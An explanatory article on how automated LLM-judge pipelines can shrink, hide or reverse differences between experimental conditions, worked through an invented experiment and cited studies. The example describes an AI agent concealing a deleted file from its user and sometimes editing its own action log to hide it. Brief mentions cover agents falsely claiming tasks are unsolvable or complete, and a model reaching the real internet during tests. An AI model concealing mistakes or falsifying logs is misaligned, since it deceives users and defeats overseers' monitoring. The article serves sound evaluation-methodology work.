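# How automated analysis can erase the differences an experiment was meant to measure

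## From transcripts to a reported result

Automated analysis of language-model outputs uses one language model to label, score or summarise text that another has produced. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text far faster than people can read it, so researchers studying a model's behaviour increasingly use a second model to read its outputs. The published result is then a percentage, an average score or a paragraph of findings, several steps removed from the first model's text.

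Much of this research consists of experiments that compare a model's behaviour in two conditions that differ in one respect, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). The contrast is the difference in behaviour between conditions that the researcher wants to estimate. If a model lies in 5% of conversations under one prompt and in 12% under another, the contrast is seven percentage points. The analysis pipeline, the series of steps that turns raw transcripts into a reported result, has to preserve that difference, but it can fail to do so even when the experiment was sound and most of the individual labels are right.

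### An invented experiment

The following example is invented, and its figures are round for convenience. An AI agent, a model that works through a task on its own using tools such as a file editor, deletes the wrong file partway through a job and later has to report to its user. Researchers test it under two system prompts, condition A and condition B, and collect 1,000 transcripts under each. Suppose a perfect reader would find the following.

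| What the agent does about its mistake | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses it fully | 600 (60%) | 600 (60%) |
| Discloses it partly | 300 (30%) | 100 (10%) |
| Conceals it | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |

In three of the 300 concealments in B, the agent also edits the log of its own actions so that the deletion no longer appears. No transcript in A contains anything similar.

The agent fully discloses its mistake equally often in both conditions. The conditions differ in the remaining 40% of transcripts, where the agent conceals its mistake three times as often under B, a difference of 20 percentage points. The falsified logs make up 0.3% of B, too few to move any average noticeably, but a safety researcher might well care about them more than about anything else in the data.

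### What each step discards

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical account of such pipelines, drawing on work at the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations that test models. Its version runs from stating the purpose of the analysis to using the results. A pipeline handles the data itself in six steps: researchers collect outputs, sample them, code or score them, summarise them, aggregate the results and report them. Studies often skip a step or merge two.

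Each step discards information, which is mostly appropriate because readers want a finding, not 2,000 transcripts. But *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026), a proposal for how to publish the records behind an agent's score, points out that a later reader cannot recover the discarded information from the reported score alone.

The first losses occur when researchers collect the transcripts. If the researchers in the invented experiment save only the agent's final message to the user, they lose the tool calls, which are the only evidence that the agent falsified a log. They may also lose whole runs. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs from their own database before analysing it, which is ordinary practice. This doesn't distort the comparison if runs break off equally often, and for the same reasons, in both conditions. But if the agent under B tends to stall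 when it should confess, deleting the stalled runs removes part of the effect. Readers usually can't check whether this has happened. Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found none that showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score.

Sampling comes next, because having a model read transcripts costs money and having a person read them costs more. A random 100 of B's 1,000 transcripts will contain about 30 concealments, enough for a reader to notice the pattern, but about 73% of such samples will contain none of the three falsified logs. Dubois and colleagues recommend deliberately oversampling rare but important categories, such as mental-health crises in a set of chatbot conversations, which works for categories the researcher already knows to look for.

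A coder, which can be a person or a model, then reads the transcripts and assigns codes, or categories, to pieces of text. One transcript might be coded "partly disclosed", for example. The codebook lists the codes and their definitions. In the invented experiment, it might define partial disclosure as admitting that something went wrong without saying what. Once a transcript is coded, any feature the code doesn't mention drops out of the analysis. An agent that hides the deletion by staying silent and an agent that hides it by editing the log are both coded "concealed".

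A real example shows how much results can depend on a codebook's definitions. Dubois and colleagues got unexpectedly low scores when testing agents on cybersecurity exercises, and suspected that the agents were refusing to do the work. They first searched the transcripts for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able", but this missed refusals in other words. So they wrote a codebook with four codes (no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal, critical refusal) and had an LLM apply it. In the results they noticed agents that had given up, claiming that the task was unsolvable or that the computer environment was broken. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include these cases, which changed what counted as a refusal in the same transcripts.

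A judge is a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 is the judge and scores each of 240 sentence completions per model for alignment, from 0 to 10. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses "judge" more narrowly, only for a model that evaluates the output of an earlier processing step, which excludes models that label text directly. A model that codes another model's transcripts is both a coder and a judge, and the distinction matters little for what follows. A score discards even more information than a code does, since two completions can each get a 4 for unrelated reasons.

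Some pipelines also include a summariser, a language model that condenses many outputs into a shorter text, for example by turning 1,000 transcripts into a page on how the agent handled its mistake. Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, uses an automated agent to put a target model through simulated conversations, then both scores and summarises the target's behaviour. Summaries can easily lose frequencies. The sentence "The agent sometimes concealed its mistake" is true of both condition A and condition B, but it omits how often the agent did so in each.

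Aggregation turns the codes or scores into a number, and different rules can give different numbers from identical codes. In the invented experiment, both conditions score 60% if only full disclosures count, but A scores 90% and B 70% if disclosures of any kind count. Masters and colleagues found that changing only the scoring rule applied to preserved outputs from existing benchmarks moved scores by as much as 20.9 percentage points. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, object in particular to reducing an agent's run to pass or fail, because this discards the actions, tool calls and reasoning behind the outcome. A coding agent that fails through a small syntax error then gets the same score as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code.

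The last step is the report, which is often only a sentence or two. Anthropic writes that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 is slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in an automated behavioural audit, and less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Readers learn the direction of each difference from this, but not its size or what the worst transcripts looked like.

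### Measuring the right thing, and measuring it well

The construct is the property that a code or score is supposed to measure, which in the invented experiment is concealment. Constructs need definitions. The word "concealment" alone leaves unclear whether an agent that writes "you may want to double-check the files" is concealing its mistake or partly disclosing it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) measures how specific a student's study goal is, using a scoring guide with three levels and a sample answer for each. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, preparing for Friday's tutorial by reading all the materials scores 1, and a goal like reading all five articles assigned on the course website scores 2.

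Many researchers give the model much less than this. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 measurement tasks for which researchers had prompted an LLM. In 29 of them, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase and did not define it. One prompt asked whether a post was offensive and left the model to decide what counted as offensive.

Validity is the degree to which a measurement tracks its construct. A coder that marks every short final message as a concealment has poor validity, because it is measuring brevity. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same answer, and researchers can test it without knowing the right answer. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested it by having the same judge score 100 completions again several times and having a second judge from a different company score them too. The brevity-measuring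 coder would do very well on the repeat test, so high reliability rules out random inconsistency but is little evidence that a coder measures the right construct.

Human coders have reliability problems too. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained contributors for three weeks to code research papers with a 37-question codebook. The contributors then matched the lead researchers' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.51.

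Two further terms, sensitivity and specificity, describe a coder's errors, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply them to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Sensitivity is the share of texts with a property that the coder marks as having it. A coder that catches 270 of B's 300 concealments has a sensitivity of 90%. Specificity is the share of texts without the property that the coder marks as lacking it. If the coder correctly clears 665 of the other 700 transcripts, its specificity is 95%. Neither figure means much alone, since a judge that answers "yes" to everything has perfect sensitivity but a specificity of zero. Lee and colleagues show that unless both are perfect, the share of texts a judge marks will generally differ from the true share.

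### Why researchers automate

The most obvious reason to automate the analysis is that there are often too many transcripts for people to read. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet during tests, after finding that this had happened in cybersecurity exercises. A first scan looked for simple signs such as public web addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript and working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review them. The search found the four incidents already known and no others of similar severity.

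Cost and consistency are the other usual reasons. Fang and colleagues note that manual coding of large collections is often expensive and slow, and that coders disagree with one another. They add that manual coding can still be cheaper for a small project, given the hours needed to write and test prompts. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), a paper on safety training, justifies its use of GPT-4o as a judge on grounds of cost, scale and consistency. The argument from consistency deserves some suspicion, because a single model applying one set of instructions may well be more reliable than a team of human coders and still make the same mistake throughout.

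The practice has spread quickly. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text-generation tasks from four major conferences on language technology. LLM judges appeared in fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, when they overtook human evaluation, at 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking a judge against people. The practice is newer in the social sciences. Desai and colleagues found LLM measurements in 27 of 2,143 papers from eight leading journals, and the researchers reported no validation for 8 of the 50 measurement tasks in those papers. Companies also rely on the practice when deciding what to say about their own models. Anthropic has used Petri, with its judge model, in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Some newer systems automate the rest of the research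 project as well as the coding.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on using LLMs to label data, and only four raised the concern that labelling errors could affect the statistical conclusions researchers draw from the labels.

### Four ways to lose a contrast

Those errors are one of four ways a pipeline can lose or distort a contrast, and the four need different remedies. For example, comparing a model's codes with a human-coded sample (a random subset of the data that people have coded) will expose many labelling errors, but it will not reveal a distinction that the codebook has no code for.

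- Coding errors can shrink a difference, or reverse it: Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows that a judge with equal accuracy in both conditions only rescales the difference, whereas a judge whose accuracy depends on the condition can change its sign.
- The categories may be unable to express the difference, as when a yes-or-no code for full disclosure yields 60% for A and 60% for B.
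- The pipeline may leave a result out, as when a summary of condition B covers the concealments and omits the three falsified logs.
- The analysing model may supply its own reading of the data, a risk that Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, describe for terms such as "toxic", where a model may apply a definition it absorbed in training instead of the one the researcher wrote.

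## How coding errors shrink, create or reverse a difference

A little algebra shows when coding errors only shrink a difference and when they reverse or create one. We can apply it to the invented experiment, in which the agent conceals its mistake in 10% of transcripts under condition A and 30% under condition B.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

Call the true rate of concealment in a condition p. The transcripts that a coder marks as concealments include real ones, which it has caught, and false alarms, which contain no concealment. The real ones make up sensitivity × p of all transcripts. Transcripts without concealment make up 1 − p of the total, and the coder wrongly marks a share of them equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two gives the rate that the coder reports:

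reported rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, as in the earlier example, catches 90 of the 100 concealments in A and wrongly marks 45 of the other 900 transcripts. It therefore reports 135 concealments, or 13.5%. In B it reports 30.5%, which is nearly right, but only because 35 false alarms happen to offset the 30 concealments it misses.

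### The same error in both conditions

The formula can also be written as (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p. If the judge is equally accurate in both conditions, the first part is the same in A and B and disappears when one rate is subtracted from the other. That leaves:

reported difference = λ × true difference, where λ = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Here λ is 0.85, so the true difference of 20 percentage points becomes 17. A perfect coder has a λ of 1, and a coder whose marks are unrelated to the content has a λ of 0. As long as λ is above zero, equal error shrinks a difference without changing its direction, and a true difference of zero stays at zero. Equal error distorts ratios more than differences. Concealment is three times as common in B as in A, but only about 2.3 times as common in the judge's figures.

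Equal error also reduces statistical power, the chance that an experiment of a given size will detect a real difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 59 transcripts per condition with a perfect coder and about 90 with this judge. That increase is manageable, but it is much larger for rare behaviour. If the true rates were 1% and 3%, a perfect coder would need about 770 transcripts per condition and the judge about 3,400, because about 85% of the transcripts the judge marked in A would be false alarms. A researcher who knows λ can divide by it to recover the 20-point difference, but as Schultzberg notes, this does not recover the lost power, because the division enlarges the margin of error along with the estimate.

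### Different error in each condition

Now let the judge's accuracy depend on the condition. Write the sensitivity gap for sensitivity in B minus sensitivity in A, and the specificity gap likewise. Putting B's own sensitivity and specificity into the formula for B and subtracting A's reported rate gives the result that Schultzberg derives:

reported difference = λ × true difference + sensitivity gap × p − specificity gap × (1 − p)

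In this formula, λ is the judge's value in condition A, and p is the true rate in B. The first term is the shrinkage described earlier. The rest is bias, which can arise even when there is no true difference. A sensitivity gap adds bias in proportion to p, because only real concealments can be missed, while a specificity gap adds bias in proportion to 1 − p.

The table applies this to the invented experiment. In every row but the first, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in condition A.

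| Judge's accuracy | A reads | B reads | Reported difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in either condition | 10% | 30% | +20 |
| Same in B as in A | 13.5% | 30.5% | +17 |
| Specificity falls to 85% in B | 13.5% | 37.5% | +24 |
| Sensitivity falls to 60% in B | 13.5% | 21.5% | +8 |
| Sensitivity falls to 30% in B | 13.5% | 12.5% | −1 |

In the last row, the condition with three times as much concealment appears to have slightly less. The order reverses when the judge's sensitivity in B falls below one third. A drop that steep would be unusual, but it could happen if the prompt in B led the agent to conceal its mistakes in fluent, reassuring reports that the judge rarely caught.

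Small differences are much easier to reverse. Schultzberg gives the example of a company that changes a customer-support agent and uses a judge to mark whether each reply resolves the customer's problem correctly. The new version gets 65% of its replies right and the old one 63%, a true gain of 2.0 points. On the old version's replies, the judge has the same sensitivity (90%) and specificity (95%) as above. On the new version's replies, its sensitivity is three points lower, at 87%, perhaps because their style is less familiar. The judge's original error rates shrink the true gain to 0.85 × 2.0, or 1.7 points, and the drop in sensitivity then subtracts 3 × 0.65, or 1.95 points. The measured result is therefore a loss of 0.25 points, and the company may well drop a change that was helping its customers.

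Collecting more replies makes this worse, because random variation shrinks as the sample grows but the bias does not. The estimate therefore converges on −0.25. With 1,000 independent replies per version, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −4.6 to +4.1, too wide to show which version is better. With 10,000, it would typically run from −1.6 to +1.1, which excludes the true gain of 2.0. With a million, it would run from about −0.4 to −0.1, and the company would have what looks like firm evidence that the new version is worse.

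At ordinary sample sizes, unequal error makes the reported difference more likely to have the wrong sign. In another of Schultzberg's calculations, the true gain is 1.6 points, the old version gets 60% of its replies right, and the judge scores 1,000 replies from each version. With the same three-point drop in sensitivity, the reported difference has the wrong sign 58% of the time, compared with about 27% from chance alone if the judge's error rates were the same for both versions.

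A researcher who can't measure the gaps may still be able to set an upper limit on them. If neither gap exceeds three points, the reported loss of 0.25 is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the change helped. Gaps of this kind matter much less when the reported difference is large. If the judge in the invented experiment reported a difference of 17 points and neither gap exceeded five points, the true difference would be between about 14 and 26.

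### Differences out of nothing

The bias can create a difference where none exists. Suppose the agent fully discloses its mistake in 60% of transcripts in both conditions. If a judge looking for full disclosure has a specificity of 95% in both, but a sensitivity of 90% in A and 80% in B, it will report full disclosure in 56% of A and 50% of B. With 1,000 transcripts in each condition, that six-point difference would pass an ordinary significance test. When the behaviour is rare, the main danger is a difference in specificity. If no agent ever concealed anything, and the judge's specificity were 95% in A and 90% in B, it would report concealment in 5% of A and 10% of B.

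Any of this can happen even if the judge doesn't respond to the condition. Suppose its only mistake is to code 30% of partial disclosures as full ones, in both A and B. With 300 partial disclosures in A and 100 in B, it adds 90 false full disclosures to A and 30 to B, and reports full disclosure in 69% of A and 63% of B. Its specificity for full disclosure is 77.5% in A and 92.5% in B, because A contains more of the kind of transcripts it miscodes.

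*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes a version of this problem that arises when researchers run two versions of an agent on the same tasks. Tasks that both versions solve, or both fail, cancel out, so the comparison depends only on the tasks where the outcomes differ. Suppose the new version solves 60 tasks that the old one failed, and fails 50 that the old one solved, for a net gain of 10. If the gained tasks are hard to judge (a λ of 0.5) and the lost ones easy (0.9), the judge will on average report 30 gained and 45 lost, a net loss of 15, even though it is equally accurate for both versions on any single task.

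These problems have long been known in statistics. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* credits the division into shrinkage and bias to papers from 1954 and 1977, and *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) calls differential error a classical problem in epidemiology, where patients might, for example, remember their past exposure to a chemical better than healthy people do. But researchers usually check a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people overall, which gives little warning of differential error. The judge that reversed the order in the invented experiment codes 85% of the transcripts correctly, and the one in the customer-support example is right about 91% of the time. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* therefore asks whether a judge's error preserves, inflates or reverses the particular contrast that the researchers have declared. *Bias and Uncertainty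 in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also treats comparing two models as more fragile than scoring one, because a correction that suits one model's outputs may not suit the other's.

### The Rohingya interviews

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) gave an early demonstration with real data. It used 2,407 open-ended interviews with Rohingya refugee and local Bangladeshi parents in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews, answer by answer. The codes captured subtle distinctions, such as the one between an ambition (a concrete goal, like becoming a doctor) and an aspiration (for example, a wish that the child live with dignity). The study focused on 19 of these codes.

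Ashwin and colleagues next gave the same job to GPT-3.5-turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The models worked from English machine translations. For each code they received a definition and four worked examples with reasoning, which was good practice at the time. The researchers took the sociologists' codes as correct and tested whether each model's errors were related to who was speaking. For many of the codes, the errors could be predicted from facts about the person interviewed, including refugee status, sex, education and income.

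GPT-3.5-turbo agreed with the sociologists on 90.9% of the individual coding decisions, but many of the codes were rare, so a coder could have reached high agreement by marking almost nothing. The models applied codes far too often, and did so more for some codes than others. Secular aspirations appeared about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' codes and about three times as often in GPT-3.5-turbo's.

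Coding errors distorted group comparisons most clearly in the code for low educational ambitions. According to the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed these significantly more often than their hosts did. With GPT-3.5-turbo's codes, the estimate changed sign and was no longer statistically significant, so a researcher relying on the model would have missed the difference. The model's codes also indicated that parents were significantly more likely to have low educational ambitions for sons, but the sociologists' codes gave no evidence of this.

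Ashwin and colleagues recommended training small statistical models on the human codes instead, using a method called iQual. Its errors were related to the speakers' characteristics for only one of the 19 codes. The comparison somewhat favors iQual, because it was trained on hundreds of interviews coded by the same team of sociologists, while the language models were given four examples per code. The researchers had also helped to develop iQual. Neither point affects the finding about the language models' errors.

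The 2023 models are now several generations old, so their error rates are of historical interest only. The journal version (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2025, *Sociological Methods & Research*) keeps the central finding and lists the newer Llama 3 among its keywords. It says training a bespoke model "may be preferable", which is a little milder than the 2023 version, which called it probably preferable.

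Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated coding tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models and three human coders, who were the researchers themselves. Each coder coded 100 texts per study using the same codebook. Apart from one older, weaker model, the language models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another, and disagreements of all kinds clustered on the same ambiguous texts. This is good evidence that recent models can code as reliably as careful people, but weaker evidence that they preserve differences between conditions. If one condition produces more ambiguous texts than the other, disagreements will concentrate in that condition, as they would with a team of human coders.

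*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether a model's error depended on the demographic group of the person whose judgement it was meant to match. The error did not depend on the group in two of three datasets. In the third, with one way of prompting, the error rate was 38% for Black evaluators and between 23% and 30% for other ethnic groups.

Differences of that size matter less than those Törnberg (2026) found in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* by varying the text while keeping its content fixed. Törnberg wrote 35 short texts in two versions, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English, and had 19 models, including GPT-5, answer yes-or-no questions about each. Averaged across the models, the share of "yes" answers for professional tone was 77 points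 lower for the vernacular version. That result is debatable because some readers would count dialect as part of tone, although Törnberg sees no linguistic basis for the penalty. The results for anger and toxicity are harder to explain away, since the shares of "yes" answers were 15 and 9 points higher for the vernacular version despite the identical content. In a separate experiment that changed only a person's first name, most gaps were much smaller, often between one and six points, though three points were enough in the customer-support example.

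### How much error would overturn a finding

Researchers who suspect differential error but can't measure it well can ask how bad it would have to be to change their conclusion. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis, which is unrelated to a coder's sensitivity. Kireyev (November 2026) provides a careful example in *RAW*. Kireyev wanted to know whether people leave a conversation when a chatbot refuses their request. Models sometimes refuse a prompt and answer a nearly identical one, so Kireyev used logs of real conversations to compare what users did next. Thirteen combinations of a model and a set of conversations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal significantly reduced the share of users who sent another message, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points.

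A language model labelled which replies were refusals, and a second model, WildGuard, was used where the first could not be. These labels determine which condition a conversation belongs to, while the outcome, whether the user wrote again, can be measured without a model. Kireyev points out that labelling errors unrelated to the outcome can only pull the estimated effect towards zero. The threat comes from errors that are related to the outcome. For example, a soft refusal such as "I can't do that, but here is something similar" might be labelled a refusal when it is an answer, and users who receive one might be unusually likely to leave.

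Kireyev therefore calculated a breaking point. Suppose some of the labelled refusals were really answers and, in the worst case, every one of those users left. Removing these conversations would raise the share of refused users who stayed. The effect disappears once the mislabelled share reaches:

1 − (share of refused users who stayed ÷ share who would have stayed without the refusal)

For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the published figures imply that about 17% of refused users stayed, while an estimated 34% would have stayed without the refusal. To cancel the effect, 51% of the labelled refusals would have to be wrong in this worst possible way. This breaking point ranged from 24% to 51% across the seven significant results. Kireyev compared the breaking points with the share of labelled refusals that WildGuard independently classed as answers, and found them 2.1 to 7.6 times as high.

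The formula overestimated how much mislabelling the results could withstand. When Kireyev switched labels in the worst-case pattern and reran the whole analysis for two of the results, one effect vanished at 24.5% instead of 28.9%, and the other at 17.6% instead of 31.5%. Both measured thresholds were still at least twice the observed disagreement. The margin was smaller for refusals mislabelled as answers, where three of the seven effects would vanish at only 1.2 to 1.5 times the observed disagreement, again under the worst-case assumption about how those users behaved.

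Kireyev also repeated the analysis with WildGuard's labels alone. Six of the seven effects kept their direction and stayed clearly different from zero, though most were smaller, and the margins of error for these results did not account for the same user appearing many times. The seventh effect, for the open model Vicuna-13b, fell from 7.1 points to 1.8 and could no longer be distinguished from zero. So the larger effects look safe from labelling error and the smaller ones less so, as the algebra predicts. However, disagreement between two judges is an imperfect measure of labelling error because it misses the mistakes they share.

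### When errors average out

Individual mistakes in automated coding average out over a large sample only under specific conditions, which are narrower than this common defence of the method suggests. Ashwin and colleagues grant that random mistakes need not lead to wrong conclusions if there is enough data.

False alarms raise a reported rate and misses lower it. Apart from chance, the reported difference equals the true one only if false alarms minus misses make up the same share of transcripts in both conditions. In the invented experiment, the equally accurate judge makes 45 false alarms and 10 misses per thousand transcripts in A, a surplus of 35. In B it makes 35 false alarms and 30 misses, a surplus of 5. The surplus is 30 per thousand smaller in B, so the judge understates the difference by three percentage points. When sensitivity and specificity are the same in both conditions,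 the surplus always falls as the true rate rises, unless the judge is perfect. Equal error rates therefore cancel out only when there is no true difference. When there is one, they shrink it by the factor λ, and collecting more data doesn't correct this.

A researcher who only wants to know which condition has more concealment can accept that. But the direction of the measured difference is reliable only if the judge's chance of error depends on whether a transcript really contains concealment, not on its condition, and λ is above zero.

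Numerical scores can measure a difference between conditions more accurately than yes-or-no codes. A judge that scores honesty from 0 to 10 may score too high as often as too low, and the errors then cancel out in each condition's average. A yes-or-no code can't err in both directions on the same transcript, because the only possible error on a real concealment is to miss it. Scores near either end of the scale have the same problem, because they have little room to err in one direction.

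The effect of coding errors on a comparison depends on whether they are differential, meaning that their rates differ between conditions, not on whether they are random, although the defence usually appeals to randomness. Fang and colleagues distinguish random error, which is unpredictable from one text to the next, from systematic error, which pushes consistently in one direction. Random error can still be differential. Suppose the true rate is 10% in both conditions, and a coder flips labels at random, 5% of them in A and 20% in B. It will report 14% for A and 26% for B. Systematic error can leave the direction of a difference unchanged. A judge that marks every very short message as a concealment will do so if such messages make up the same share of the concealments in A as in B, and the same share of the other transcripts in A as in B.

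High accuracy limits how much coding errors can distort a comparison, but it doesn't prevent distortion. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that a model with 95% accuracy can still cause "arbitrary bias" if its errors are related to what the researchers are studying. That overstates the danger for a simple comparison of two rates, because the number of errors limits the bias. If 2,000 transcripts are split evenly between two groups, 95% accuracy means 100 errors, which in the worst case all shift the difference in the same direction, by a total of 10 points. That is enough to reverse a true difference of five points, but not one of 20.

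Researchers have to check whether the errors are unrelated to the condition, and the check takes more data than they tend to expect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examined why models invent references. Partway through data collection, the judge began to rely less on evidence and to class more citations as fabricated. The researchers noticed, specified a test for whether the shift affected some conditions more than others, and had a subset of items judged again. They detected no such difference, but they had only about 62 items per condition and said the result did not rule one out. With that many items and a sensitivity near 90%, the margin of error on a difference in sensitivity is about 11 points either way. Narrowing it to three points, the size of the gap in the customer-support example, would take nearly 770 items per condition that truly have the property.

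## When the categories or the judge cannot register the difference

A codebook that puts different outcomes in the same category can hide the difference between two conditions, even when the coder labels every transcript correctly. Even with the right categories, a judge can hide a difference if it gives the same verdict when the feature being measured changes.

### Merging categories

Suppose the researchers in the invented experiment use only two codes, "fully disclosed" and "not fully disclosed". The second code covers both partial disclosure and concealment, so it applies to 300 partial disclosures and 100 concealments in A, and to 100 partial disclosures and 300 concealments in B. The reported rate is 40% in both conditions, which hides the 20-point difference in concealment. The coder's sensitivity and specificity are both 100%, so there is no coding error to correct.

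The difference in a merged category is the sum of the differences in its parts. From A to B, concealment rises by 20 points and partial disclosure falls by 20, so a category that combines them shows no change. Merging full and partial disclosure would preserve the whole difference, because only partial disclosure changes. A merge therefore hides part or all of a difference only when the merged outcomes move in opposite directions. This can easily happen in safety experiments, because a condition that makes a model behave worse may turn mild cases into severe ones, and a broad code for "problem behaviour" covers both.

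### From codes to themes

Many qualitative studies start without a codebook. In thematic analysis, a coder writes short codes while reading and later merges them into broader themes. In the invented experiment, the codes might include "mentions an unspecified problem", "suggests checking the files", "leaves out the deletion" and "says all files are intact". All four would fit under a theme called "incomplete reporting of errors", which would again cover 40% of the transcripts in each condition. Because the coder groups codes by similarity of meaning, nothing in the procedure prevents merging codes that distinguish the conditions.

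Researchers usually pool the codes from all conditions before grouping them, because if a model wrote separate codebooks for conditions A and B, the results might differ only in wording. But pooling makes it easier to lose a code distinctive to one condition, since it may look like a minor variant of a code common in both.

*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to interviews from an experiment with 31 disabled university students. In the experiment's four conditions, a robot or a smart speaker either directed students to university services or helped them think through a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 coded the interviews in four batches, pooled the codes and merged those it treated as redundant into shared themes. A human researcher analysed the same interviews separately. The two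 sets of themes agreed at 0.231, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical grouping.

The study did not test whether differences between the four conditions survived. One of Claude's five themes compared the modes of interaction, so the contrast did not disappear entirely. But remarks that the human researcher had grouped under "power dynamics", a theme about control and empowerment, were spread fairly evenly across three of Claude's themes. This left no single category to count when checking whether the robot raised more of these concerns than the speaker did.

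Single codes can lose detail in the same way. One student worried that robots might have viewpoints "like sexism, racism, and ableism". The human code was "Concern over ableism and other biases", while Claude's was "Concern about AI bias and discrimination", which doesn't distinguish ableism from other kinds of discrimination. The study examined only six passages closely, including this one, and a single researcher rated them.

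### Fewer and larger themes

There is some evidence that models merge more than people do. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (Jeldtoft and Yousef, 2026), the small open model Mistral 7B and an experienced researcher both analysed the same 291 segments of Danish interviews about family life between the 1950s and 1970s.

| | Human researcher | Mistral 7B |
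|---|---|---|
| Themes | 19 | 10 |
| Average number of codes per theme | 20.8 | 46.7 |
| Codes in the largest theme | 54 | 148 |
| Share of all grouped codes in the largest theme | 14% | 32% |

At least one of the model's large themes, "Impact of Feminist Movements", combined opposites. Its 125 codes included both "supportive attitude" and "non participation in feminist activism of the 80s". Counting this theme in two groups of interviewees would show how often feminism came up, but not whether the people in either group had taken part in it.

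The procedure probably explains some of the merging. The model built its first themes from 12 randomly chosen codes, then tried to fit the remaining codes into them one at a time. It could add themes only after 20 codes had failed to fit any existing theme. Jeldtoft and Yousef suggest that the early themes absorbed later codes as a result. A larger model, or one that could see all the codes at once, might produce finer themes.

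There is much less evidence on individual codes. Three people and the model each coded the same five segments. Each person used eight or nine distinct codes and the model used four, but the model also assigned fewer codes in total. Five segments are also too few to establish a pattern. On the full set, the model assigned more codes per segment than the human researcher did (2.33 against 1.85). Two experts who did not know which codes came from the model rated its coverage of the five segments slightly higher than the people's (3.40 against 3.13 out of 5).

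Other comparisons are similarly mixed. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), a human coder produced 7 broad codes with 65 narrower ones under them, about nine each, while the models had only two or three narrower codes under each broad one. But the models used four broad codes for the realism of a virtual-reality simulation, where the human used one. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) tested GPT-5, a much stronger model than Mistral 7B. GPT-5's agreement with human coders, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grouping, was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes, not far below the human coders' consistency of 0.68.

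More codes aren't necessarily better. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) found that human coders often added unnecessary complexity, although their codes were rated higher than the models' on difficult sentences. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators who did not know the source of each code preferred the model's code to the human one in 58 of 95 choices, and described the models' codes as concise and specific. But these ratings concern one passage at a time, and a code can describe its passage well while being too general to distinguish it from a passage in the other condition. The evidence that models lose distinctions is stronger for themes than for codes, and the largest gap comes from a small model used with a procedure that favoured large themes.

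### When model coders discuss their codes

Some pipelines have several models discuss their codes, in the hope that they will correct one another. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, simulated 7,500 such discussions. They used 500 online comments, which were chosen partly because human annotators had disagreed about them. Groups of two, three or five models proposed codes for the comments and revised the codes over one to five rounds.

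In one discussion, five models started with different codes, including "Misguided Compassion", "Criticizing Enabling Culture" and "Compassion Fatigue & Blaming Policy". They all ended with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique", which omitted the idea that compassion enables bad behaviour. In another discussion, the models settled on "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", which was clearer than most of their first attempts and kept the central meaning.

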